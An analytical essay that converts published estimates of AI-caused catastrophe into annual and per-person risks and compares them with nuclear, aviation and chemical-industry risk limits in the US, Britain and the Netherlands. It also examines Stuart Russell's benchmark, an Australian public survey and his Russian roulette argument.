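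The replacement was the *large early release frequency*, which covers only major releases that happen before people close to the plant can evacuate. In 1997 the staff proposed one in 100,000 per reactor-year, a figure derived from the objective for prompt deaths. If core damage happens once in 10,000 years and the containment building fails in one case in ten, a large release happens roughly once in 100,000 years. If such a release has no more than about a one in 20 chance of killing an average person within a mile, that person's risk stays below one in 2 million a year.

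None of these numbers is a condition of a licence, because the commissioners decided in 1990 that risk assessments were too uncertain for that. To get a licence, a company must comply with detailed regulations on design, construction, testing and operation, and the NRC presumes that a plant which complies is adequately safe. The NRC uses the goals to help judge whether those regulations are strict enough overall, and whether a new requirement would improve safety enough to justify imposing it on existing plants.

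The benchmarks affect individual plants when an owner asks to change something. If a plant's core damage frequency is above one in 10,000, the NRC expects the owner to propose changes that lower the risk or leave it the same, but it doesn't automatically close the plant. Critics of AI companies who say that reactors "must" stay below one in 10,000 are therefore overstating the legal position, though not how safe the plants are by the NRC's own estimates. The risk assessments that the agency had sampled by 1990 put plants comfortably within the health objectives, and risk estimates for new designs are at least ten times lower than for existing reactors.

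### Changes to the US rules since 2025

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to license reactors faster and undertake a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. In March 2026, the NRC approved Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that companies can choose instead of the existing ones (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). The rules took effect on 29 April (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*).

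Part 53 gives risk calculations a more formal role. For most of the accidents they analyse, applicants must demonstrate an appropriate level of safety using "comprehensive risk metrics" that the NRC finds acceptable, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). For the accidents that a plant's safety systems must be designed to handle, Part 53 sets a fixed limit of 25 rem over two hours on the radiation dose at the site's boundary.

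The most disputed change concerns radiation doses. US plants have had to keep people's exposure below fixed limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. According to the American Institute of Physics, the executive order said that ALARA lacks a sound scientific basis and told the NRC to reconsider its reliance on it. On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed removing ALARA. The agency would keep the main dose limits for workers and the public, but Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that it would raise the dose limits for effluents, the radioactive material that plants discharge. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the agency was "not lowering the standard for safety".

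Removing the ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") standard would weaken the pressure on operators to reduce radiation exposure below the dose limits. *Trump NRC Seeks To Eliminate Longstanding Radiation Safety Practice* (McDermott, 2026) explains that the limits set a maximum and ALARA pushes exposure below it. The proposal to drop ALARA would not change the benchmarks for core damage and large early releases.

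The NRC published a second proposal on the same day, a 553-page revision of reactor licensing that Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, called possibly the most consequential in a generation. In October it finalised a rule that lets companies rely on earlier approvals of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War (NRC). In November it narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which drafted the first safety goals, to novel designs and other issues that matter most for safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Neither the October rule nor the November change sets a new figure for acceptable risk.

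### British nuclear sites and ALARP

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is also rewriting its guidance. It published a draft in July 2026 and expected to issue the final version in December, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). The draft divides risk into three bands. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, developed this scheme for nuclear power stations and later extended it to industry as a whole. A yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public, or one in 1,000 for a worker, is unacceptable. A risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable" for both. A risk between these levels is tolerable if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

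ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) sets the two boundaries for any individual's risk of death from nuclear accidents, on or off the site, at one in 10,000 and one in a million a year. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, the boundaries are one in 100,000 and one in 10 million a year for all accidents at the site combined. The death toll includes everyone who would eventually die from the radiation, including people far away who develop cancer years later.

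The requirement that applies between the boundaries is *ALARP*, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". It comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". UKOPA (2025), the association of British pipeline operators, describes how an operator compares the money, time and trouble a safety measure would take with the harm it would prevent. The operator must adopt the measure unless these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

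Suppose a plant has a one in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that would kill ten people, and a new valve would cut that to one in 100,000. Over 30 years the valve would prevent 0.00009 × 10 × 30 = 0.027 deaths on average. If the operator values preventing one death at £2 million, the benefit is £54,000. A valve that costs £200,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if a cost is "grossly disproportionate" only when it exceeds ten times the benefit, the operator must pay up to £540,000 and so must install the valve.

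Under ALARP, a British operator whose risk is just inside the tolerable band must still make every reasonably practicable improvement. An old plant above the unacceptable boundary may sometimes keep running if its operator can show that no such improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk. Otherwise, inspectors should consider shutting it down.

ONR states that its risk framework has "no legal status" and exists to help inspectors decide where to direct their attention. The new draft makes this more explicit by renaming the lower boundary from "basic safety objective" to "regulatory focus level". Below that level, inspectors should not ask for more improvements. ONR (2026) explains in its consultation document that these levels aren't targets for operators. Under the draft, an operator can't justify a period of high risk only by pointing out that it is short,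 or by averaging it over a longer period.

The licence is the binding part of the British system. Nobody may install or operate a nuclear installation without one, and the licence holder must produce an adequate *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the plant is safe. For a complex plant, this includes a probabilistic risk assessment. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety report for a new reactor design, compares the calculated risks with the regulator's numerical targets to support the argument that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

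These boundaries may soon change. A government taskforce concluded that ministers, rather than individual regulators, should define how much risk is tolerable (NEI Magazine). The government then promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and to set up an expert panel on how the nuclear sector applies the three bands, with a report due by June 2026 (Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*). ONR plans to update its risk framework once it has the panel's findings.

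### One in a billion per flight hour

The smallest figure in the comparison comes from the certification of large aircraft. A *catastrophic failure condition* is a failure that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many aboard, such as the loss of all flight controls. In the United States, the probability of such a failure should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites this limit in a survey of risk limits that AI companies could learn from.

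Aviation regulators arrived at this number from the accident record of earlier aircraft, in four steps:

1. Serious accidents from all causes happened about once per million flight hours.
2. About a tenth of them were due to failures of the aircraft's systems, which is one per 10 million flight hours.
3. New aircraft should do no worse than that.
4. An aircraft was assumed to have about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing one in 10 million equally among them gives one in a billion for each.

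The figure of 100 failure conditions was a convenient assumption, because a manufacturer can't add up the risks of every system until it has analysed them all. Giving each condition a fixed share of the allowed risk lets engineers work on the brakes and the flight computers separately.

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour therefore applies to a single failure condition. For all of an aircraft's systems together, the figure is a hundred times higher, or one in 10 million. Neither figure covers most causes of serious accidents, including pilot error and bad weather. An aircraft could have 100 failure conditions, each at the limit, and still have a serious accident about once per million flight hours if other causes led to accidents at their historical rate. That is a thousand times the rate people may imagine when they hear that aircraft must be safe to one in a billion.

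US and European aircraft certification rules also state the limit in words, requiring that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable". The number appears in guidance on how to comply. The rules separately require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

To show compliance, the manufacturer lists what each system does, works out what would happen if it failed and classifies the failure by severity. Less severe failures are allowed to happen more often. The usual limit is one in 10 million per flight hour for a "hazardous" failure, which might kill a few of the people aboard, and one in 100,000 for a "major" one. Engineers then trace the combinations of faults that could produce each serious failure and calculate their probability, averaged over the length of a typical flight. Airlines can't carry passengers in the aircraft until the regulator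 has reviewed this work and certified the design.

### Chemical sites and the people around them

A chemical plant's danger to the public depends largely on what is near it, so regulators control the surrounding land as well as the plant. The Netherlands has the clearest numerical limit. Its regulators calculate the yearly chance that an accident would kill a person who stood unprotected at a given spot all year. They then draw a line around the site through the spots where this chance is one in a million, and homes, schools and hospitals are not allowed inside it.

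Dutch policymakers derived the limit in the 1980s from the death rate of children in their early teens, the age group least likely to die. About one in 10,000 of these children died each year, and the policymakers decided that a hazardous activity should add no more than 1% to that rate. Like the NRC, they allowed industry to add a small fraction to a risk that people already faced. The Dutch fraction is ten times the NRC's, but it applies to a lower starting risk.

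The Environment and Planning Act, a major reform of Dutch planning law that took effect on 1 January 2024, kept one in a million as a binding limit for homes and other vulnerable buildings. For less vulnerable buildings, such as small offices, one in a million is a standard that authorities may depart from if they have good reasons.

Britain also sets zones around hazardous sites, but uses them to give advice. HSE typically defines three, based on the yearly chance that a person there would receive a "dangerous dose" of heat, blast or toxic gas. Such a dose would cause severe distress to nearly everyone and could kill the most vulnerable. The inner, middle and outer zones end where the yearly chance falls to one in 100,000, one in a million and about one in 3 million. HSE advises against ordinary housing in the inner zone, against schools in the inner and middle zones, and against the largest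 and most sensitive developments, such as big hospitals, in all three. The local council decides and may overrule the advice.

On their own sites, British chemical operators have the same duty as nuclear operators to reduce risks to a level that is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Those that hold large quantities of dangerous substances must also send the authorities a safety report before they build a new site and again before they start it up. The report must show that they have identified the major accidents that could happen and taken the necessary measures to prevent them.

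### F-N curves and large accidents

Limits on individual risk don't tighten as more people move near a hazardous site. To control the number of deaths in one accident, regulators use the *F-N curve*, a graph that shows how often accidents killing N or more people happen, or are allowed to happen, for each N. Both axes are usually logarithmic, with each step ten times the last.

Suppose a plant could have three accidents: a leak that kills two people once in 1,000 years on average, a fire that kills 20 once in 50,000 years, and an explosion that kills 200 once in a million years. An analyst adds the frequencies of the fire and the explosion to get the frequency of accidents with at least 20 deaths, about one in 48,000 a year. Only the explosion kills at least 200, so the frequency for that number is one in a million a year. Plotted against the number of deaths, these frequencies form a curve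 that falls from left to right, and the regulator compares it with a limit line on the same graph.

The slope of the limit line shows how strongly the regulator objects to large accidents. Under a proportionate limit, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The Dutch guide value was steeper. It allowed accidents with N or more deaths at a frequency of up to 0.001/N² a year, so accidents with ten times the deaths had to be 100 times rarer.

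British policy gives a limit for only one size of accident. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on the risk it judged society had been willing to tolerate around Canvey Island, a cluster of oil and chemical sites in the Thames estuary. Analysts often extend the limit to accidents of other sizes by making the maximum frequency inversely proportional to the number of deaths.

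| Deaths in one accident | Dutch guide value, per year | Proportionate line through the British point, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |

The plant in the example is well within the British line, but it exceeds the Dutch value about eightfold at 20 deaths and fortyfold at 200. The two columns are not equivalent, because a British operator below the line must still reduce its risk under ALARP, while the Dutch value was a reference point that authorities could exceed if they gave reasons. ONR's upper boundary for 100 deaths, one in 100,000, is ten times stricter than the British line, and its lower boundary equals the Dutch value. The figures for 100 deaths therefore differ by up to a factor of 1,000.

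The Dutch guide value of 0.001/N² is no longer part of national law. Since 2024 the rules have instead defined areas around a site that a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could reach, and local authorities must take into account the risk to groups of people there. They may still use the old value as a yardstick, but national rules do not require it.

Several arguments support demanding more than proportionate reductions. A disaster that kills 1,000 people can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community, as 1,000 separate fatal accidents would not. It can also damage an entire industry, and the NRC noted in 1986 that severe reactor accidents erode public confidence in nuclear power. Estimates for the largest accidents are also the least certain, which supports leaving a wider margin.

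The main objection to giving large accidents extra weight is that each victim's life matters equally, however many others die. A regulator that spends more to prevent 100 deaths in one explosion than 100 deaths in separate leaks will save fewer lives with the same money. Regulators haven't settled the matter. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed a mild version of the extra weight, which raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 1,000 people would then have counted as about 4,000 deaths. The NRC did not include this factor in its final objectives.

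### Limits, goals and design targets

The same number can have quite different consequences depending on whether it is a binding limit, a goal or a design target. The Dutch limit on individual risk, one in a million, is binding, so the authorities must not allow a new house where the risk is higher. The NRC's 0.1% is a goal, which the agency uses mainly to check its own regulations. A design target is what engineers aim for, often with a margin. In the 1980s, US reactor designers adopted a target core damage frequency of one in 100,000 for their next generation of plants, a tenth of the NRC's benchmark. The NRC welcomed the target but refused to make it a requirement.

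These are all "limits" in the sense that each is a level above which a regulator or company wants something to change, but the word makes industrial regulation sound more mechanical than it is. Koessler and colleagues found that companies in most industries compare their estimates directly with a threshold before a major decision, whereas US nuclear regulators mainly use theirs to work out which safety measures to require.

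Nearly all the figures apply to one reactor, one site or one type of failure. None caps the total risk from an industry, so a country that builds twice as many reactors can double its yearly chance of core damage without any plant exceeding the benchmark. Public bodies set all the figures except the reactor designers' target, which was stricter than the official one. These bodies consulted the companies they regulate, and in some cases the public, but made the final decisions themselves.

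Companies must give regulators evidence of safety before a hazardous activity begins. A reactor company needs a licence before it can run the plant, an aircraft maker needs a certificate before airlines can carry passengers, and the operator of a large British chemical site must submit a safety report before the site starts up. If the evidence is inadequate, the regulator can refuse permission without proving that an accident would happen.

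## Putting both numbers on one scale

Comparing a catastrophe estimate with an industrial risk limit means matching the period, the people at risk, the amount of activity and the size of the harm. Each adjustment can greatly narrow or widen the gap between them.

Most of the calculations below use Hubinger's estimate because he specified both an event and a period. He said "more than 10%", so using exactly 10% understates his view. For a low estimate, they use the median superforecaster's 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, from the 2022 tournament.

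### From a decade to a year

Suppose every year carries the same risk, r. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − r)^T. If the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is P, then (1 − r)^T = 1 − P, which gives:

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

For Hubinger, P is 0.1 and T is 10. The tenth root of 0.9 is 0.9895, so r is 0.0105, or 1.05% a year. Dividing 10% by ten gives almost the same answer, but this shortcut is less accurate for larger probabilities. A 50% chance over ten years is 6.7% a year, while dividing by ten gives 5%.

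| Estimate | Period | Annual risk | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Hubinger) | 10 years | 1.05% | 95 |
| 10% | 30 years | 0.35% | 285 |
| 20% | 30 years | 0.74% | 135 |
| 25% (Amodei, who gave no period) | 10 years | 2.8% | 35 |
| 25% (the same) | 75 years | 0.38% | 260 |
| 5% (AI Impacts median, extinction or disempowerment) | 100 years | 0.051% | 1,950 |
| 3% (AI experts in the 2022 tournament) | 78 years | 0.039% | 2,560 |
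| 0.38% (superforecasters in the same tournament) | 78 years | 0.0049% | 20,500 |

Amodei's 25% works out to 2.8% a year if he meant the next decade, or 0.38% a year if he meant the rest of the century. Nothing he said on stage favours either reading, so converting his figure to an annual risk requires assuming a period, and that choice can change the result sevenfold.

The formula also assumes that the risk is the same every year, which is reasonable for floods and roughly so for an ageing reactor. It's a poor model for AI if the danger is concentrated at one moment. Koessler and colleagues suggest that the risks could come largely from a few decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. Suppose a company first trains a dangerously capable system in the eighth year of Hubinger's decade. The risk might be close to zero for seven years, 10% in the eighth, and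 close to zero again if all goes well. The formula's average of 1.05% a year would understate the risk in the eighth year and overstate it in the others.

Averaging makes the worst year look about ten times safer than it is, and Britain's draft nuclear guidance tells operators not to do it. But a brief danger adds up to less risk than one that continues for generations. Someone living beside a nuclear plant with a one in 10,000 chance each year of dying in an accident there would face a 0.6% chance over 60 years. Hubinger's 10% is about 17 times that, whereas the annual figures differ by a factor of about 100.

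### One person's risk

Individual risk is the easiest basis for comparison because extinction would kill everyone, so its probability is also each person's risk of dying from it. Hubinger's estimate of 1.05% a year is about 100 times the one in 10,000 that Britain treats as "unacceptable" for a member of the public. It is about 10,000 times the "broadly acceptable" level of one in a million, which is also the Dutch limit for homes near chemical sites. It is about ten times the British boundary for nuclear workers, who are paid for the work and can leave.

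The superforecasters' estimate implies an annual risk of about one in 20,000. That is half the British "unacceptable" level and about 50 times the "broadly acceptable" level, so it would fall in the middle band, where the ALARP duty applies. On individual risk alone, a British inspector might accept the superforecasters' figure if AI companies had taken every reasonable precaution, but Hubinger's figure is far too high to accept.

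### Comparing a reactor, a fleet and a whole technology

Estimates of AI catastrophe cover all AI companies combined, so the closest nuclear equivalent is the world's fleet of about 440 reactors. If each reactor were exactly at the US core damage benchmark of one in 10,000 a year, the fleet would average 440 × 1/10,000 = 0.044 core damage accidents a year, or about one every 23 years. The chance of at least one in a decade would be 36%.

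Hubinger's 10% is well below 36%, so a nuclear meltdown somewhere is more likely than an AI catastrophe if one compares whole industries and ignores the consequences. AI is more worrying because a catastrophe would do more harm than core damage, which may kill nobody.

Comparing expected deaths takes the size of the harm into account. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) cites the NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which put the upper bound for the worst reactor accident at 3,000 early deaths and 60,000 later cancer deaths. If every core damage accident were that bad, a very pessimistic assumption, a world fleet at the benchmark would kill 0.044 × 63,000, or about 2,800 people a year on average. A 1.05% yearly chance of killing eight billion people comes to 84 million a year, which is 30,000 times as many. The true gap would be larger, because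 most core damage accidents would kill far fewer than 63,000 people.

One could instead divide the AI risk among the companies. If five companies contributed equally to Hubinger's 10%, each would account for an annual risk of about 0.21%, or 21 times the British "unacceptable" level. This seems generous to the companies, because everyone is exposed to all five at once, whereas few people live beside more than one or two nuclear plants.

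A company could make its share look smaller still by counting only its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds relative to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many AI organisations increasingly use this concept, but inconsistently. If competitors would build the same system anyway, one company's marginal risk could be close to zero while the total stayed at 10%. A reactor's owner can't use this argument, because the core damage benchmark applies to the plant whether or not another company would have built one.

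The aviation limit needs the most conversion because it applies per hour of flight. A year has 8,766 hours, so 1.05% a year is about 1.2 in a million per hour. That is 1,200 times the limit for a single catastrophic failure condition and 12 times the figure for all of an aircraft's systems combined.

Hubinger's estimate is also close to the historical accident rate from which regulators derived the limit. It is roughly the risk of spending the entire decade in the air on airliners of that era. Few people would accept that risk, but it is much less dramatic than a one-in-ten chance of dying on the next flight.

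A one-in-a-billion risk also accumulates across a fleet. One participant in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a mailing-list discussion that Koopman (2024) joined, assumed that airliners fly 10 to 15 hours a day. He calculated that an event with this probability would then cause a catastrophic accident every 6 to 10 years. If each aircraft had 100 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, the world would see one of these accidents every three to five weeks. It doesn't, so real aircraft must be much safer than the limit requires.

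### Scaling the limits to eight billion deaths

Limits on accidents that kill many people apply to extinction without extrapolation, because an event that kills eight billion people also kills 50 or more. Hubinger's estimate is about 50 times the British criterion for industrial sites, which is one in 5,000 a year for 50 or more deaths. It is about 1,000 times the stricter upper boundary for British nuclear sites, which is one in 100,000 a year for 100 or more deaths.

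These are minimum gaps, because they treat extinction as no worse than an accident that kills 100 people. To take account of the difference, one can extend the limits to the whole human population. If the allowed frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the British criterion becomes:

1/5,000 × 50/8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year

That is one in 800 billion, or roughly one in a trillion. The former Dutch guide value, 0.001/N², falls with the square of the number of deaths and becomes:

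0.001/(8,000,000,000)² = 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year

The table divides each AI estimate by each limit. A gap below 1 means that the estimate is within the limit.

| Basis of comparison | Industrial figure | Gap at 10% in ten years | Gap at 0.38% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more deaths, British industrial sites | 1 in 5,000 a year | 50 | 0.2 |
| Death of one person, British nuclear "unacceptable" level | 1 in 10,000 a year | 100 | 0.5 |
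| 100 or more deaths, British nuclear upper boundary | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1,000 | 5 |
| Death of one person, British "broadly acceptable" level and Dutch limit | 1 in a million a year | 10,000 | 50 |
| Prompt death of a neighbour, US reactors | 1 in 2 million a year | 21,000 | 100 |
| Expected deaths, all reactors at the US benchmark with the worst accident every time | 2,800 a year | 30,000 | 140 |
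| 1,000 or more deaths, Dutch guide value | 1 in a billion a year | 10 million | 50,000 |
| British criterion extended to eight billion deaths | About 1 in a trillion a year | 8 billion | 40 million |
| Dutch guide value extended to eight billion deaths | About 10⁻²³ a year | 7 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁸ |

The gap for Hubinger's estimate thus ranges from about 2 to about 21 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Most of that range comes from the last two rows, which deserve very little weight.

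One problem is that the result depends almost entirely on the slope of the line. Officials chose the slopes for chemical plants, and those who based the British figure on Canvey Island were not considering human extinction. The British and Dutch limits differ by a factor of 500 at 50 deaths. Extending the lines over eight more orders of magnitude, to eight billion deaths, increases the difference to a factor of 80 billion.

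The extended limits are also far below the natural risk of catastrophe. An asteroid as large as the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, about 8,000 times more often than the extended British limit would allow. The extended Dutch limit permits one extinction in about 60 billion trillion years, several trillion times the age of the universe. No test or analysis could demonstrate such a low frequency, because the chance of a mistake in the analysis would be far larger.

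A limit can still take the size of the harm into account. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing limits for AI misuse on expected harm, which amounts to a proportionate line. For each scenario, an analyst would separate the harm that would happen without AI from the extra harm that AI makes possible. But this approach covers people who use AI for things like cyberattacks or biological weapons. Hubinger was worried about AI systems that automate AI research, and the proposal takes a different approach to those.

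### Stuart Russell's benchmark

In a late 2025 interview with Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow."

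Russell didn't say what annual AI risk his multiple was based on, but he seems to have assumed about 0.1%. One in 100 million multiplied by 100,000 is one in 1,000, and so is one in a billion multiplied by a million. At that rate, it would take 105 years to reach a 10% chance of catastrophe.

The interview quotes estimates of 25% from Amodei, 20% from Musk and 10% from Pichai, although in ControlAI's collection Pichai calls the risk "pretty high" without giving a percentage. Even the lowest estimate, 10%, comes to 0.14% a year when spread over the 75 years to 2100, which is close to Russell's implied figure. If the 10% applies to a single decade, as Hubinger's estimate does, AI would be between one million and ten million times too dangerous by Russell's standard. Russell's multiple is therefore cautious if one accepts his limits.

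The limits are harder to defend. In a December 2025 press release from the Future of Life Institute, Russell asked AI companies for proof that they could reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in 100 million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements" (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). This doesn't match what he told Whitworth, where one in 100 million was the looser limit for extinction and the reactor figure was ten times higher.

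Neither number is a general requirement for reactors. The NRC's benchmark for core damage is one in 10,000 a year, a thousand times higher than Russell's meltdown limit. Its guideline for large early releases of radioactivity is one in 100,000 a year. The closest match is Britain's lower boundary for accidents that kill 100 or more people, one in ten million a year, but operators don't have to meet it.

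Russell's limit for reactor meltdowns is too strict. His limit for human extinction is only 10 to 100 times lower, which is surprisingly lenient given that a meltdown might kill nobody. Under a proportionate rule, the extinction limit would be far lower.

If one keeps Russell's 10-to-100-fold step but starts from the NRC's real benchmark, the limit for extinction would be between one in 100,000 and one in a million a year. Hubinger's estimate would exceed that limit by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and Russell's own implied risk of 0.1% would exceed it by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Russell's claim that the risk is far too high still holds after this correction, but his figure of "100,000 to a million times" is too large.

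Russell seems aware that a single number is not enough. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he said that AI companies should have to prove their systems safe, but that exactly what "safe" means is hard to define for AI, though fairly easy for an aircraft. At an AI summit in India, he urged governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", NDTV reported. This approach is closer to how regulators use F-N curves, and would allow one limit for a failed power grid and a much lower one for extinction. It would also answer the question "How safe is safe enough?", which *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) says AI safety frameworks fail to address.

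### The SARA survey and its 4,000-fold gap

Russell chose his own limit, while University of Queensland researchers asked the public what safety standards they expected of AI in the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of the 933 Australians who took part expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation.

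Eighty per cent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

Most respondents wanted the government to do more. When they had to choose, 74% were more worried that it would regulate AI too little than too much. 72% wanted it to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation, and 83% thought regulation already lagged behind the technology. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Asked what stops people using AI, 57% chose privacy concerns and 32% chose distrust of the companies that make it. About nine in ten said measures such as mandatory safety tests, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers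 would increase their trust.

The main comparison is between the aviation standard and forecasts of AI risk. Noetel puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at one in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year. He puts the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher, or 30,000 times higher according to AI experts, and compares the lower multiple to five Dreamliners crashing every day. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) repeats both multiples and names a technical report of 26 November 2025 as the survey's source.

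One risk is given per flight and the other up to 2100, but Noetel seems to have compared deaths per year on both sides, judging by the reference to Dreamliners. Four thousand times 150 is 600,000 deaths a year, or about 1,640 a day, enough to fill five Dreamliners with about 330 people each.

One can reproduce both multiples from the 2022 forecasting tournament. Noetel cites forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100. These match the tournament's medians for superforecasters and AI experts on an AI catastrophe, which it defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Combining them with the same groups' medians for extinction gives the following:

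| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills 800 million people | 2% × 800 million = 16 million | 12% × 800 million = 96 million |
| Extinction | 0.38% × 8 billion = 30 million | 3% × 8 billion = 240 million |
| Total expected deaths by 2100 | 46 million | 336 million |
| Per year, over 75 years | 620,000 | 4.5 million |
| Divided by 150 airline deaths a year | 4,100 | 29,900 |

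The results are close enough to 4,000 and 30,000 that Noetel's team probably did a similar calculation. Dividing each person's yearly AI risk by the risk of one flight would have given about 2,300 and 17,000, so the multiple doesn't appear to mix the two units. The calculation counts extinction twice, since extinction is also a catastrophe, but this inflates the results by less than 10%.

The figure for airline deaths makes more difference. IATA (2026), the airlines' international trade association, counted 244 deaths on board in 2024 and 394 in 2025, with a five-year average of 198. The lower multiple remains large but falls from 4,100 to about 3,100 with the average, or to about 1,600 with the 2025 figure.

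Comparing yearly deaths avoids setting one aircraft against a whole technology, because the figures cover all of aviation and all of AI. But it averages the risk of flying over everyone on Earth, including people who never fly. The superforecasters' estimate of AI risk would be about 580 times the risk of flying for someone who takes four flights a year, and about 23 times for someone who takes a hundred.

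The image of daily crashes is more misleading than the arithmetic. Noetel writes that Australians "currently face" this level of risk, but the forecasts cover the rest of the century and don't imply that AI is killing 1,640 people a day. The forecasters thought a catastrophe would most likely never happen, but saw a small chance of one that would kill an enormous number of people. That can average out to the same number of deaths as daily crashes, but the AI figure is entirely a forecast, whereas anyone can check the record of airline crashes.

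The survey answers also don't all imply the same limit. A 1% risk of catastrophe, spread over 75 years, is about one in 7,500 a year. If the catastrophe is extinction, that is slightly above the risk Britain considers "unacceptable" for one person and far above the risk of commercial flying. Although 94% of respondents wanted AI to be as safe as flying, only half refused the 1% risk when the question offered a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life in return.

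## The Russian roulette argument

The SARA survey asked 933 Australians whether they would accept a risk of catastrophe, though their answers were not binding. Nobody has asked the rest of the eight billion people who would share the risk, which is the subject of Stuart Russell's best-known complaint. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said governments were allowing "private entities to essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", and called this "a total dereliction of duty". Courthouse News published his interview with the news agency AFP as *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*.

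Russell had already used the image in late 2025 on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. According to TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*, he directed it at the company leaders, who quote high odds of disaster and keep building. He complained that they had asked nobody's permission. In New Delhi he put more of the blame on governments, because he thinks the leaders are partly trapped. He believes each of them "wants to disarm" but can't do so alone. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports his reasoning that competitors would overtake them and investors would throw them out.

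### One chamber in six

A revolver with one round in six chambers has a 16.7% chance of firing. That is within the ranges that Amodei (10–25%) and Musk (10–20%) have given, and somewhat above the 10% that Hubinger treats as a minimum. The match is inexact because Amodei's figures aren't specifically for extinction, although TeamDay lists his 25% as an "extinction risk".

The philosopher Toby Ord had used the same fraction and image in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He defined this as human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. His figure covers every cause, including engineered pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. AI is the largest risk, at one in ten. Someone who applies one in six to AI alone is therefore more pessimistic than Ord,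 and much more so if they mean the next decade. Spread evenly, one in six is about 0.18% a year over a century and 1.8% a year over ten years.

Russell's argument has four premises:

1. The leaders of AI companies believe that what they are building has something like a one in six chance of killing everyone.
2. The people exposed to this risk have not consented to it.
3. Exposing people to a large risk of death without their consent is wrong, unless some strong condition holds.
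4. No such condition holds.

If all four premises are true, the leaders are acting wrongly. Russell's charge against governments depends on a fifth, that a government has a duty to stop private companies from doing this to its citizens.

### Do the leaders believe it?

The argument's first premise holds for only some AI leaders. LeCun thinks the risk is tiny, and Altman and Hassabis have avoided giving percentages.

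Some critics doubt that AI insiders believe their own warnings. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, writes that he knows some signatories of that summer's open letter from AI company employees and believes all of those he knows are sincere. He suspects that people look for hidden motives partly because the alternative, that the warnings are sincere, is disturbing. This is one person's opinion of his acquaintances, and the letter contains no percentages, but his opinion is weak evidence against the idea that the alarm is only marketing.

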